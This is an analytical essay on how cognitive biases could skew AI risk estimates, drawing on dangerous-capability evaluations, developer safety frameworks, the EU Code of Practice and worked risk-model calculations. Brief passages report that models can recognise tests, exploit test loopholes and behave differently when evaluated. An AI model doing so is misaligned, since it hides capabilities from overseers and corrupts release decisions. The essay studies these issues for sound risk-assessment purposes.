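# Streetlight Effects and Anchoring on Measured Capability in AI Risk Estimates

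## How an AI risk estimate combines measured and unmeasured factors

An AI risk estimate is a judgement of how much harm people could do with an AI model, or the model could do by itself, and how likely that harm is. Companies that build AI use these estimates to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and governments use them to write rules. Researchers can test what a model is able to do, repeatedly and before anyone outside the company has used it, but they mostly cannot test how many people would attempt an attack with its help, or how the targets and the authorities would respond. An analyst has to combine the measured factors with the unmeasured ones, and may give the measured ones more weight than they should have.

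### What capability tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare one model with another. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, a task that could cause serious harm. A test can be both, such as a set of fifty computer systems with planted security flaws, scored by how many the model breaks into. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses dangerous capability evaluations. Staff choose tasks to represent what a misuser would need from the model, run the model on them, and compare its score with a level they set beforehand. If the model scores below that level, the company can argue that misuse of that kind is implausible and that no special safeguards are necessary.

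The results are concrete, since a score is usually a count of tasks done. They are also repeatable, because a second team that runs the same test on the same model in the same way should get about the same score. Few other inputs to a risk estimate are repeatable. But a repeatable score may not mean what people take it to mean. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that performance varies a good deal with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the skill of the user. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

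The choice of task matters at least as much. CSIS compares two biology studies of uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from having the AI. In one, non-experts who used a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work itself. A reader who knew only the first result would be far more alarmed than one who knew only the second.

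### The four factors

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their model of AI-assisted cybercrime on four factors, which in simplified form multiply together:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

The number of actors is how many people, groups or states (usually called threat actors) try this type of attack during the year. Attempts per actor is how often each one tries. The probability of success is the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, from first access to final damage. Harm per success is the average damage from a successful attack, in money or lives.

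Other analysts divide the same quantity slightly differently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes FAIR as the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk. FAIR has a single factor for the frequency of threat events, where the formula above has two. The equation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has terms for attack volume, probability of success, harm per successful attack, and the conditions under which the developer releases the model.

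Intent, a threat actor's willingness to attempt a given harm, affects the first two factors. Estimates usually express it as an attempt rate, the number of attacks attempted in a year per actor or per million people. Defender response is what targets, companies and authorities do to prevent, detect or limit attacks, including the changes they make as AI improves. It mainly affects the last two factors, since a repaired security flaw lowers the chance of success and a good backup lowers the damage. It can also affect the first two, because arrests remove actors and a target that never pays gives criminals less reason to try.

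Capability most directly affects the probability of success, but an AI model could change any of the four factors. People who previously lacked the skill may attempt attacks, a tool that works through the night may increase the number of attempts, and a stronger tool may let attackers pursue more valuable targets. A capability test is therefore relevant to every factor but directly measures none of them. Even the probability of success depends on real people attacking real defenders, so estimating it from a test score requires judgement. CSIS uses the analogy of a ladder, in which an actor already has some rungs, such as money, materials or expertise, and AI adds others. The same model can put a well-equipped laboratory within reach of the goal while leaving a novice far from it.

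Suppose that 1,000 criminals in a country try to extort small firms by locking their files. Each makes two attempts a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $100,000. That gives 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and $10 million of expected harm a year. Now suppose a new AI model appears, and tests indicate that it doubles the success rate against firms with their current defenses.

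| Case | Actors | Attempts per actor | Probability of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1,000 | 2 | 5% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Success rate doubles, nothing else changes | 1,000 | 2 | 10% | $100,000 | $20 million |
| Criminals also try three times as often | 1,000 | 6 | 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
| Firms use the same AI to repair their systems, and attempts stay at two | 1,000 | 2 | 4% | $100,000 | $8 million |

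The test result is identical in the last three rows, yet the harm ranges from below its old level to six times that level. An analyst who has only the test result can tell that the risk doubles if nothing else changes, but not how large it was before. To estimate its size she needs all four numbers, and if her count of criminals is wrong by a factor of ten, her total will be wrong by the same factor.

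Multiplying averages can also give the wrong total when the attackers who succeed most often also make the most attempts. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 criminals are professionals who succeed half the time, and that the other 900 never succeed. The average success rate across criminals is still 5%. If the professionals make eleven attempts each and the amateurs one each, the average number of attempts is still two, but 550 attacks succeed instead of 100. The total therefore depends on who is willing to attack as well as how many. This is one reason to estimate separately for different classes of attacker, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does with five tiers that run from low-skill, high-volume attackers to state-level operators.

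### Thresholds in place of a risk calculation

Developers of frontier models usually apply certain safeguards if a capability result passes a threshold, without first carrying out this multiplication. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At Critical capability, the same condition also applies to development.

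In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that internal tests and expert assessments could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, then an upcoming model. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. This uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to tighten its security controls, pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them, and begin monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The announcement contains no estimate of how many attackers might use such a model or what damage they would do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies reacted similarly in 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models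 would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

One argument for this approach, made by Shah and colleagues, is that the harms are so severe that a developer cannot wait to observe them before deciding what to do. To set the thresholds, analysts first work out which threat actors might be involved, what they would do with the model and how much damage to expect. Only then do they pick the capabilities that can stand in for risk. The thresholds therefore already include some judgement about intent, but the practice gives analysts no reason to revisit that judgement each time they get a new score.

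Murray and colleagues object that a company cannot know how much its safeguards reduce risk, or whether they are sufficient, if it never measures that risk. They consider a capability result an imperfect proxy for risk because it leaves out how threat actors behave and the particular path to harm.

Current frameworks partly address this criticism. OpenAI's includes an assessment of how likely severe harms are once its safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework of "critical capability levels" to include explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 it added another category, tracked capability levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, goes furthest of the three. It still has a table that matches capability thresholds with safeguards. One threshold is the ability to give significant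 help with chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. This specifies a kind of actor but not how many such people would want to try. However, the company also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with an analysis of the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards and an assessment of the overall level of risk. The policy does not specify the form of that assessment, so a verbal judgement would satisfy it.

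### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet that duty, and the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to model each systemic risk as well as test for it. They must specify the pathways by which the risk could come about and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. But the estimate may be purely qualitative, such as a score of "moderate". The number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors appear in an appendix, within one entry on a long list of possible sources of risk.

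Capability has a more definite role when signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, because they must use measurable risk tiers defined in terms of model capabilities. They may add risk estimates and the model's behavioural tendencies. For some risks, a signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the sources of risk. The Code's example is that capabilities may improve after the assessment.

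The standards of evidence also differ. The Code requires model evaluations to be reproducible and defines what that involves. For risk modelling and risk estimation, it requires methods that are at least "state of the art", but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define these methods and that specialists have not agreed on what they are. Even in model evaluations, companies have a lot of discretion. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make biological risk evaluations hard to compare across companies.

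### Human intent and the propensities of AI models

"Intent" in these estimates normally means human intent. Shah and colleagues separate misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. For misalignment, the counterpart of intent is the model's propensity, meaning how often it behaves in a certain way when it could do otherwise. The formula still works with small changes, since one can count a model's opportunities to do harm and estimate the share in which it would try.

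Propensity is easier to study than human intent in one respect, because a developer can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times. But a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. Capability is again easier to test, and Anthropic accepts that an early argument for the safety of its systems may rest heavily on the limits of what they can do. It expects evidence about propensities to become part of the argument as those limits fall away.

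### The dispute

Critics argue that analysts give measured capability too much weight, whether through the streetlight effect (looking where evidence is easy to get), anchoring (staying too close to the first number seen), or the related biases of quantification fixation and omission neglect. Risk estimates that follow test scores more closely than the link between capability and harm warrants would support this criticism. Others object that nobody can test an estimate of intent, so an analyst who gives intent more weight can arrive at almost any total and never be shown wrong. Forecasts of attack attempts would support this objection if they did no better than guesswork, or if no later event could have contradicted them.

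## Streetlight effect, anchoring and two related biases

Any of the four biases could make a risk estimate follow test scores too closely, but they act at different points in an analyst's work. The streetlight effect influences which evidence she looks for, and omission neglect influences which causes she thinks of. Anchoring affects the number she assigns to a factor. Quantification fixation affects how much that factor counts when she, or an official reading her report, makes a decision. A remedy for one bias may do nothing for another. For example, more research on criminals would not help an official who already has good evidence about them but disregards it because it is in words rather than numbers.

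### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is named after a joke. A policeman finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight and asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. In the post *Joke*, O'Toole (2013) traced the anecdote back to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, where the lost object is a two-dollar bill. Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have used the phrase "the principle of the drunkard's search" to criticise behavioural scientists who collect whatever evidence is easy to get, even if it has little to do with their question.

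Unlike the drunk man, researchers usually don't know that they are looking in the wrong place. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) contrasts him with someone who has no idea where he lost his wallet. For that person, searching under the lamp first is a good strategy, as long as he is prepared to search the dark alley later. Similarly, an analyst can reasonably begin with capability tests, but she makes a mistake if she keeps testing when she would learn more from a first look at the attackers than from another test.

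A whole field can show the streetlight effect even if everyone reasons correctly. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model to show how. Several people choose among projects that have a low, medium or high value. They know the odds but not the value of any particular project. Everyone chooses twice, and after the first round they all see the value of every project that somebody tried. If several people pick the same project, each gets its full value.

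In one example from the paper, five people choose among five projects, each with a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. With no information, people spread out in the first round and earn 3.6 each on average. In the second round, they all take the best project found, which is worth about 11 on average, bringing the average total to 14.6 each.

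Now suppose that everyone learns at the start that one particular project is worth 6. A person who takes it twice earns 12. A person who tries an unknown project first earns 3.6 on average, then has a one-in-five chance of moving to a project worth 15 and otherwise takes the known project, for an expected total of 11.4. Nobody explores, so the group never finds a project worth 15, and the accurate information leaves each member 2.6 worse off. If one person explored, she would earn 0.6 less on average and each of the other four would earn 1.8 more, but she has no reason to explore because she receives none of their gain.

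The known project has to be good enough to tempt people. If they learn that one project is worthless, they avoid it and explore the others much as before. If they learn that a project is worth 15, they have no reason to keep looking.

Hoelzemann and colleagues then had 180 people from a university subject pool in Vienna play a version of this game online in groups of five. Each of five mountains hid a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, in ascending order of value. When the game revealed no gem in advance, groups found a diamond in every round that contained one. When it revealed a ruby, they found a diamond in only 46% of such rounds. They also explored 45% of the hidden mountains instead of 83%, and earned about 5% less. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference. Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain could profit from it, revealing a ruby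 still reduced exploration but not earnings. When only the first player could profit, revealing a ruby had no effect on exploration.

The same paper looks for this pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. By 1982, researchers had identified a moderately promising gene for Tangier disease, a rare disorder of cholesterol metabolism. They concentrated on it, and found the gene that causes the disease only in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, early work turned up only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, after a similar number of publications.

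To test whether this holds generally, Hoelzemann and colleagues graded the genes linked to several thousand diseases by strength of evidence and noted the best gene found for each disease by 2000. In the abstract, they report that diseases with a promising but suboptimal early gene were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases with only weak early leads. In their main analysis of 4,760 diseases, the difference was smaller, at 10.5 points, with a delay of about 1.7 years. The gap reached 16.5 points only in the quarter of diseases with the fewest lead investigators. Among the diseases with the most investigators, it was about 4 points and not statistically significant.

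Some diseases may have no strong gene to find, in which case researchers were right to stay with a moderate one. Hoelzemann and colleagues checked this by looking only at diseases for which someone eventually found a strong gene, and the delay remained. They also used the fact that researchers tend to study genes that humans share with laboratory mice first, because it is cheaper. Whether those genes are moderately promising for a given disease is largely luck, so the comparison is closer to an experiment. The estimated effect is far larger, at 60 points, but the comparison group includes diseases for which researchers had already found a strong gene, so the figure is not comparable with the 10.5. The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

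The problem arises in this model without any error of reasoning, because whoever explores pays for information that everyone else gets free. AI companies may face a similar incentive. A capability test can be good enough for a company's own release decision, while a study of how often criminals attempt a certain attack would cost the company money and help its competitors just as much. This is an analogy, since the evidence comes from gem hunters and geneticists. Looking for the effect in an AI risk estimate means examining where analysts put their effort as well as the numbers they produced. It would be reasonable to suspect the effect if they retested capability for every new AI model but reused an old guess for the attempt rate, even though that guess accounted for most of the uncertainty in the total.

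### Quantification fixation

People may also favour numerical evidence even when they have evidence on every factor. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Twenty showed this effect, and the other tested a possible explanation for it.

In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a five-star hotel at $400 a night and a three-star hotel at $100. Half saw the ratings as numerals and the prices as rows of cash symbols, while the other half saw the prices as numerals and the ratings as rows of stars. Among those who saw numerical ratings, 51.6% chose the five-star hotel, compared with 33.0% of those who saw numerical prices.

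The pictures could partly explain this, because the difference between $100 and $400 may look larger than the difference between one cash symbol and four. In a later experiment, Chang and colleagues therefore used words instead, and told participants exactly which percentage each phrase stood for. Two thousand people imagined promoting one of two software engineers. One engineer was more likely to advance through the ranks (95% against 80%), and the other was more likely to stay with the company (90% against 70%). Some participants saw both criteria in the same format, which gives two baselines.

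| Format of the two criteria | Share who chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both in numbers | 27.9% |
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Advancement in numbers, retention in words | 44.2% |
| Retention in numbers, advancement in words | 21.8% |

The baselines do not differ significantly, so numbers by themselves did not change what people wanted. But mixing the formats moved choices towards whichever criterion had the numbers.

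Chang and colleagues attribute this mainly to how easy numbers are to compare. It is easy to see that 95 is 15 more than 80, but judging the distance between "almost certain" and "very good chance" takes some thought. If that is the reason, numbers that are harder to compare should weaken the effect, and they did in an experiment on public works projects. When the scores were simple, such as 75/100, showing a project's benefit to the community as a number instead of a bar raised support for the more beneficial project from 75.0% to 84.1%. When the scores were awkward fractions such as 51/68, the effect disappeared, and support was slightly lower with numbers (72.7%) than with bars (78.4%).

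Other explanations had less support. Participants choosing between restaurants did not consider a criterion more important when it was expressed as a number. The effect also did not depend on apparent precision, since it persisted when people saw a price range of $25 to $45 instead of a single figure. This suggests that adding an error margin to a benchmark score would not by itself stop readers from giving the score too much weight.

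Chang and colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers resist the effect. In their study, 602 American adults decided which of two charities would receive a real donation. Skill at mathematical problems made no significant difference, but people who said they were comfortable with numbers were more prone to the effect than people who were not.

The mistake can also cost money. In a hiring experiment, participants chose a worker using two test scores and earned a bonus that depended on the worker's quiz result. One score predicted quiz results better than the other. Participants earned 6% less when only the less predictive score was given as a number.

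These experiments all measured choices between options. A risk estimate that multiplies four factors has some protection from the bias, because every factor must be a number before the calculation can begin. The danger is greater when an official has to weigh a benchmark score against a verbal judgement of intent, such as "moderate", in the same report. The EU Code of Practice permits such reports. One could test for the bias by replacing "moderate" with the range of attempt rates that its author had in mind. If the official then reached a different decision, the format had influenced the first one. Finding that she gave the score more weight than the verbal judgement would not be enough, because the score may also be the better evidence, whereas the two formats in the experiments carried the same information.

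### Omission neglect

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people judge a tree for a car that does not start. The complete version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

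Other participants saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism. Leaving a cause out of the diagram does not make it less common, so these participants should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures in that category. By those students' estimates, the right figure for the shorter tree was about 47%, but the group that saw the shorter tree put it at 14%. They spread most of the missing share over the branches they could still see.

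Experienced garage mechanics made the same error. They noticed more of what was missing than the students did, but still raised their estimate for "all other problems" to only about half of what it should have been. A later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) fits this result. Participants who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully.

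Whether this is a mistake depends on why people do it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and put a corroded battery cable under "battery" where someone else would put it under "other". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which would be sensible if that person knew the subject. Russo and Kolzow found that difficulty thinking of missing causes was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that unclear categories added to it. So trust in the person who drew the tree cannot explain all of the error.

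Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. AI risk assessments could easily have this problem. Suppose a report has four separate lines for a model's results in finding software flaws, writing attack code, moving through a network and avoiding detection, but only one for "threat actor intent". The layout alone may lead a reader to think that capability accounts for most of the risk, even if every line is accurate.

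Omission neglect can make an estimate too high or too low. An analyst who lists only the attacks that existing tests cover may assign almost no probability to attacks that nobody has thought to test, and so underestimate the harm. An analyst who lists only the technical steps of an attack may overestimate the harm by forgetting ordinary ways it could fail, such as an arrest, a quarrel between accomplices or a bank that blocks the payment. A colleague could check for this bias by adding a plausible missing branch and asking for a new estimate. If the new branch receives a substantial share and the "other" category hardly shrinks, the original estimate had not accounted for it.

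### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described the best-known experiment on anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel landed on 10, and 45 when it landed on 65. The estimates therefore differed by 20 points, about 36% of the 55-point difference between the arbitrary anchors. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

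An anchor can also come from the estimator's own unfinished calculation. In an experiment in the same article, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

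They used the same idea to explain why people misjudge chains of events. If a bag contains 90% red marbles, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row (putting the marble back each time) is 48%. If the bag contains 10% red marbles, the chance of drawing red at least once in seven tries is 52%. Yet people would rather bet on seven reds in a row, apparently because they start from the chance of red on a single draw (90% or 10%) and stay too close to it.

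Both situations occur in risk estimates. An attack usually has to succeed at several steps, so an analyst who starts from a high score on one step will tend to overestimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds. But many people may try, and if she starts from the low chance that a single attempt succeeds, she will tend to underestimate the chance that at least one does. Anchoring on a measured number can therefore bias a risk estimate in either direction. Writing out the multiplication removes this particular error, which is a good reason to use explicit risk models.

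The basic anchoring finding has held up well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological effects with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples. Their four anchoring questions, which included the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, all produced larger effects than the original study. Results are weaker for the prices people would pay or accept. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated a well-known experiment in which an arbitrary price had influenced how much people wanted to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect. The stronger results are more relevant to estimates of an attempt rate, because an attempt rate, like the population of Chicago, is a fact about the world that the estimator does not know.

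Anchoring affects professionals too. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents in Tucson visit a house and study a thick packet of information that differed between agents only in the asking price. The agents' valuations moved by about 41% of the difference between the highest and lowest asking prices, and business students' valuations moved by about 48%. Few of the agents mentioned the asking price among the things they had relied on. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of loaded dice before choosing a sentence. Those who rolled a total of nine gave about eight months on average, and those who rolled three gave about five.

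### When the anchor is informative

Any influence the wheel and the dice had was an error because they were irrelevant to the question, but a benchmark score is relevant to risk. If one model can break into 20 of 50 test systems and its successor can break into 40, a competent analyst should usually raise her estimate of the probability of success. Critics who point out that risk estimates rise with test scores have therefore not yet shown bias.

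Showing anchoring requires knowing how much the estimate should have risen, which depends on how closely the test resembles a real attack. If the 50 systems have the same weaknesses as the computers of ordinary small firms, and nobody is defending either, the estimate should rise a great deal. If real firms have monitoring and the test systems have none, it should rise less. The correct response is somewhere between ignoring the score and copying it, but an analyst cannot determine where from the anchoring experiments.

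The estate agents' situation is the closest to hers. In an ordinary sale the asking price carries some information, because the seller may know things about the house that the agent does not. It misled agents in the experiment only because the researchers had made it up. Relying on the asking price could therefore work quite well for agents in their jobs, even though it led to errors in the study. The same may be true of an analyst who stays close to test scores.

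Researchers can detect anchoring without knowing the right answer. They could give two groups of analysts the same file, with the test score on the first page for one group and on the last page for the other. Because the evidence would be identical, a consistent difference between the groups' estimates would be an error, however informative the score was. Researchers could also compare how much a score changes analysts' estimates of the probability of success with how much it changes their estimates of the attempt rate. Some effect on the attempt rate is reasonable, but if the score affected both estimates equally, the analysts would need to explain why.

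Anchoring pulls an estimate towards whichever number the analyst sees first, which need not be a capability score. An analyst who begins with last year's attempt rate may stay too close to it, and one who has just read a forecast of a million deaths may start from that figure. The bias supports the critics' case only if analysts see the capability score before they think about the other factors. This order is likely when a new model's test results are the reason for making the estimate.

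### Two hard cases

Suppose an analyst spends a year on capability tests alone. She reports that a new model doubles the success rate of extortion attacks on small firms, but that the resulting harm could be anywhere from $2 million to $200 million a year because she does not know how many criminals will try. She has studied only what she could measure, but she has not given it too much weight, since her wide range reflects how much she does not know. She therefore shows neither anchoring nor omission neglect.

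Whether this is a streetlight effect depends on what else she could have done with the year. If nobody could have learned much about the criminals in that time, she searched sensibly. If the police had offered her their records and she ran a fifth test instead, that was a streetlight effect, and reporting an honest range does not excuse it. If she had reported $18 million to $22 million because repeated tests varied by that much, she would have shown omission neglect, because that range includes the uncertainty of the test but not the uncertainty about the criminals. Even her honest report could mislead an official who remembers "doubles" and forgets the rest.

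An analyst can fill in all four factors and still have the model's score as her only evidence for each of them. Suppose the score has doubled, so she doubles the number of criminals, the attempts each one makes, the probability of success and the harm per success. With the figures from the earlier example, expected harm rises from $10 million to $160 million a year. Her report would pass a checklist designed to catch omission neglect or quantification fixation, because it includes every factor and gives each one a number.

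She might still be right, since a new model can change all four factors. The test is whether anything she could have learned about criminals would have changed her attempt rate. If she looked at police records, found that attempts had barely changed after earlier models, and still estimated close to a doubling, she probably anchored on the score. If she never looked, the streetlight effect is the better description, because the fault lies in her search. Either way, her report looks more complete than the one with the wide range, although it contains no more evidence and readers learn less from it about what she does not know.

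### How far the results apply to risk analysts

Many of the participants in these experiments were students or paid volunteers who spent a few minutes on a question that did not matter to them. A risk analyst may spend weeks on an estimate, and colleagues will check it. She also knows her subject, which seems to help a little. The mechanics did better than the students with the incomplete fault tree, and the estate agents did slightly better than the business students, but both groups of professionals still made the same kinds of errors.

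Expertise may protect people who estimate AI risk less against these biases than it protects mechanics. A mechanic finds out what was wrong with nearly every car he repairs, so over the years he learns how often each part fails. People who estimate the risk of attacks with biological weapons may never see one in their careers. They can become experts in the biology and still have no more practice than anyone else at estimating how many people will attempt an attack. However, a written model requires them to state each factor and multiply the factors properly, which participants in the anchoring experiments had no time or means to do. It is hard to say which difference matters more, and nobody has yet run the anchoring experiment on people who estimate AI risk.

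The evidence that analysts are prone to quantification fixation is more indirect, because Chang and colleagues tested no professional risk analysts. Comfort with numbers made people more prone to it, and analysts are presumably comfortable with numbers, so training in statistics is unlikely to cure it. But this extrapolates from charitable donations by the general public to technical work in which analysts often have to put a number on everything anyway. The officials and executives who read the finished report are more like the people in the experiments, because they have to choose between options using a page that mixes scores with adjectives.

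The streetlight effect hardly depends on expertise. The geneticists in the study by Hoelzemann and colleagues were specialists in the diseases they worked on, and everyone in the model calculates correctly. If AI risk research has the same incentives, better-trained analysts would still run the cheap test, and someone would have to pay for the expensive study of attackers.

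## When relying on the best-measured factor is correct

Laid out step by step, the charge against analysts who rely on capability tests is this:

1. Analysts can measure capability more precisely than the other factors in a risk estimate.
2. Risk depends on all of the factors.
3. The other factors are at least as uncertain as capability.
4. Analysts nevertheless let capability dominate.
5. Their estimates are therefore distorted.

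It doesn't matter here which of the four biases is responsible. Some steps in the argument have more support than others, though, and even if all the premises are true, the conclusion does not follow for every kind of estimate.

### What a precise score leaves open

A team can measure a model's score on a set of tasks quite precisely, but the factor in the risk formula is the probability that a real attack succeeds. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a system that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard test. It will probably answer about 60% of other questions from the same set, but attackers do not draw their tasks from that set.

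They also argue that a test can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory flaw). When another project gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Repeating the original test would presumably have given about 5% again, so a score can be highly repeatable and still far understate the model's capability.

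Some evidence suggests that the probability of success is better known than the other factors. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor in a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm would change as AI models passed harder benchmark tasks. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. But Murray and colleagues accept that this difference could arise simply because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. Test scores are therefore more precise than estimates of the other factors, but it is doubtful whether the probability of success, which the scores are supposed to inform, is too.

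### When capability alone can settle the level

Because the factors multiply, risk depends on all of them, but if any one is zero, the risk is zero. A model that cannot help with any step of an attack therefore adds no risk of that attack, however many people want to carry it out. The added risk would also be zero if nobody attempted the attack, but there is no way to show that nobody will.

A capability result near zero can therefore support a claim about how much risk a model adds, while a high result cannot. But Barnett and Thiergart trust low results least, because a model that fails a test may succeed with better tools. They allow that testers could in principle rule out misuse of a current model if they were better than the attackers at finding what it can do, for example because they had access to a version without safety training. That advantage could be enough against amateurs, but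 a state may have as much skill as the testers, and anyone who steals the model has the same access.

### How uncertainties combine

When the result is not close to zero, the analyst needs to know how much a precise capability factor improves the total. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log(risk) = log(actors) + log(attempts per actor) + log(probability of success) + log(harm per success)

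If the errors in the four factors are independent, the variances of these logarithms add. (Variance is a measure of spread, the square of the standard deviation.)

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that her figures for attempts per actor and harm per success are within a factor of 10 of the truth, in either direction. For the number of actors and the probability of success, she is 90% sure that she is within a factor of 3. Suppose also that each factor has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each range then covers the same number of standard deviations, so she can add the squares of their widths. The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1 and that of 3 is 0.477, which gives:

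1² + 1² + 0.477² + 0.477² = 2.455

The square root of 2.455 is 1.567, and 10 to the power of 1.567 is about 37, so her total is probably within a factor of 37 of the truth. This is less than the 900 she would get by multiplying 10 × 10 × 3 × 3, because four large errors are very unlikely to all be in the same direction. If her best guess is $10 million of harm a year, her 90% range runs from about $270,000 to $370 million.

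Now suppose she learns the exact probability of success from a perfect test. That removes one of the smaller terms, and the total is within a factor of 31. With the same best guess, her range still runs from about $320,000 to $310 million.

| What the analyst learns | 90% range of the total, either way |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | factor of 37 |
| The exact probability of success | factor of 31 |
| The exact probability of success and number of actors | factor of 26 |
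| Attempts per actor to within a factor of 3 instead of 10 | factor of 20 |
| The exact number of attempts per actor | factor of 16 |

A rough improvement in a poorly known factor can be worth more than exact knowledge of a better known one. She would gain as much by narrowing her range for attempts per actor from a factor of 10 to a factor of 7.6 as by learning the exact probability of success.

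Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence without much justification, and the assumption matters. If her errors about attempts and harm always went in the same direction and by the same proportion, the total would be uncertain by a factor of about 129 instead of 37. Dependence can also make capability tests more valuable. Suppose criminals try more often when attacks work, so that her errors about attempts and success have a correlation of 0.5. Her total would then start out uncertain by a factor of about 52, and learning the exact probability of success would reduce this to about 25, because she would also learn something about attempts. Critics who say that a capability test hardly narrows a risk estimate are therefore assuming that it provides little information about the other factors.

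### How uncertain the other factors are

The ranges in this example are realistic for at least one published model. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. His attempt rate for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology is 0.3 per million a year, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 3. His range for deaths in an epidemic, 100,000 to 10 million, also spans a factor of 100. He is more confident about the number of people able to engineer a suitable virus (23,000 to 405,000) and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic (10% to 40%). Without further help from AI, he expects about 2,000 deaths a year (146 to 35,000). He attributes most of the width of that range to the attempt rate among biologists and the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic, neither of which a capability test measures.

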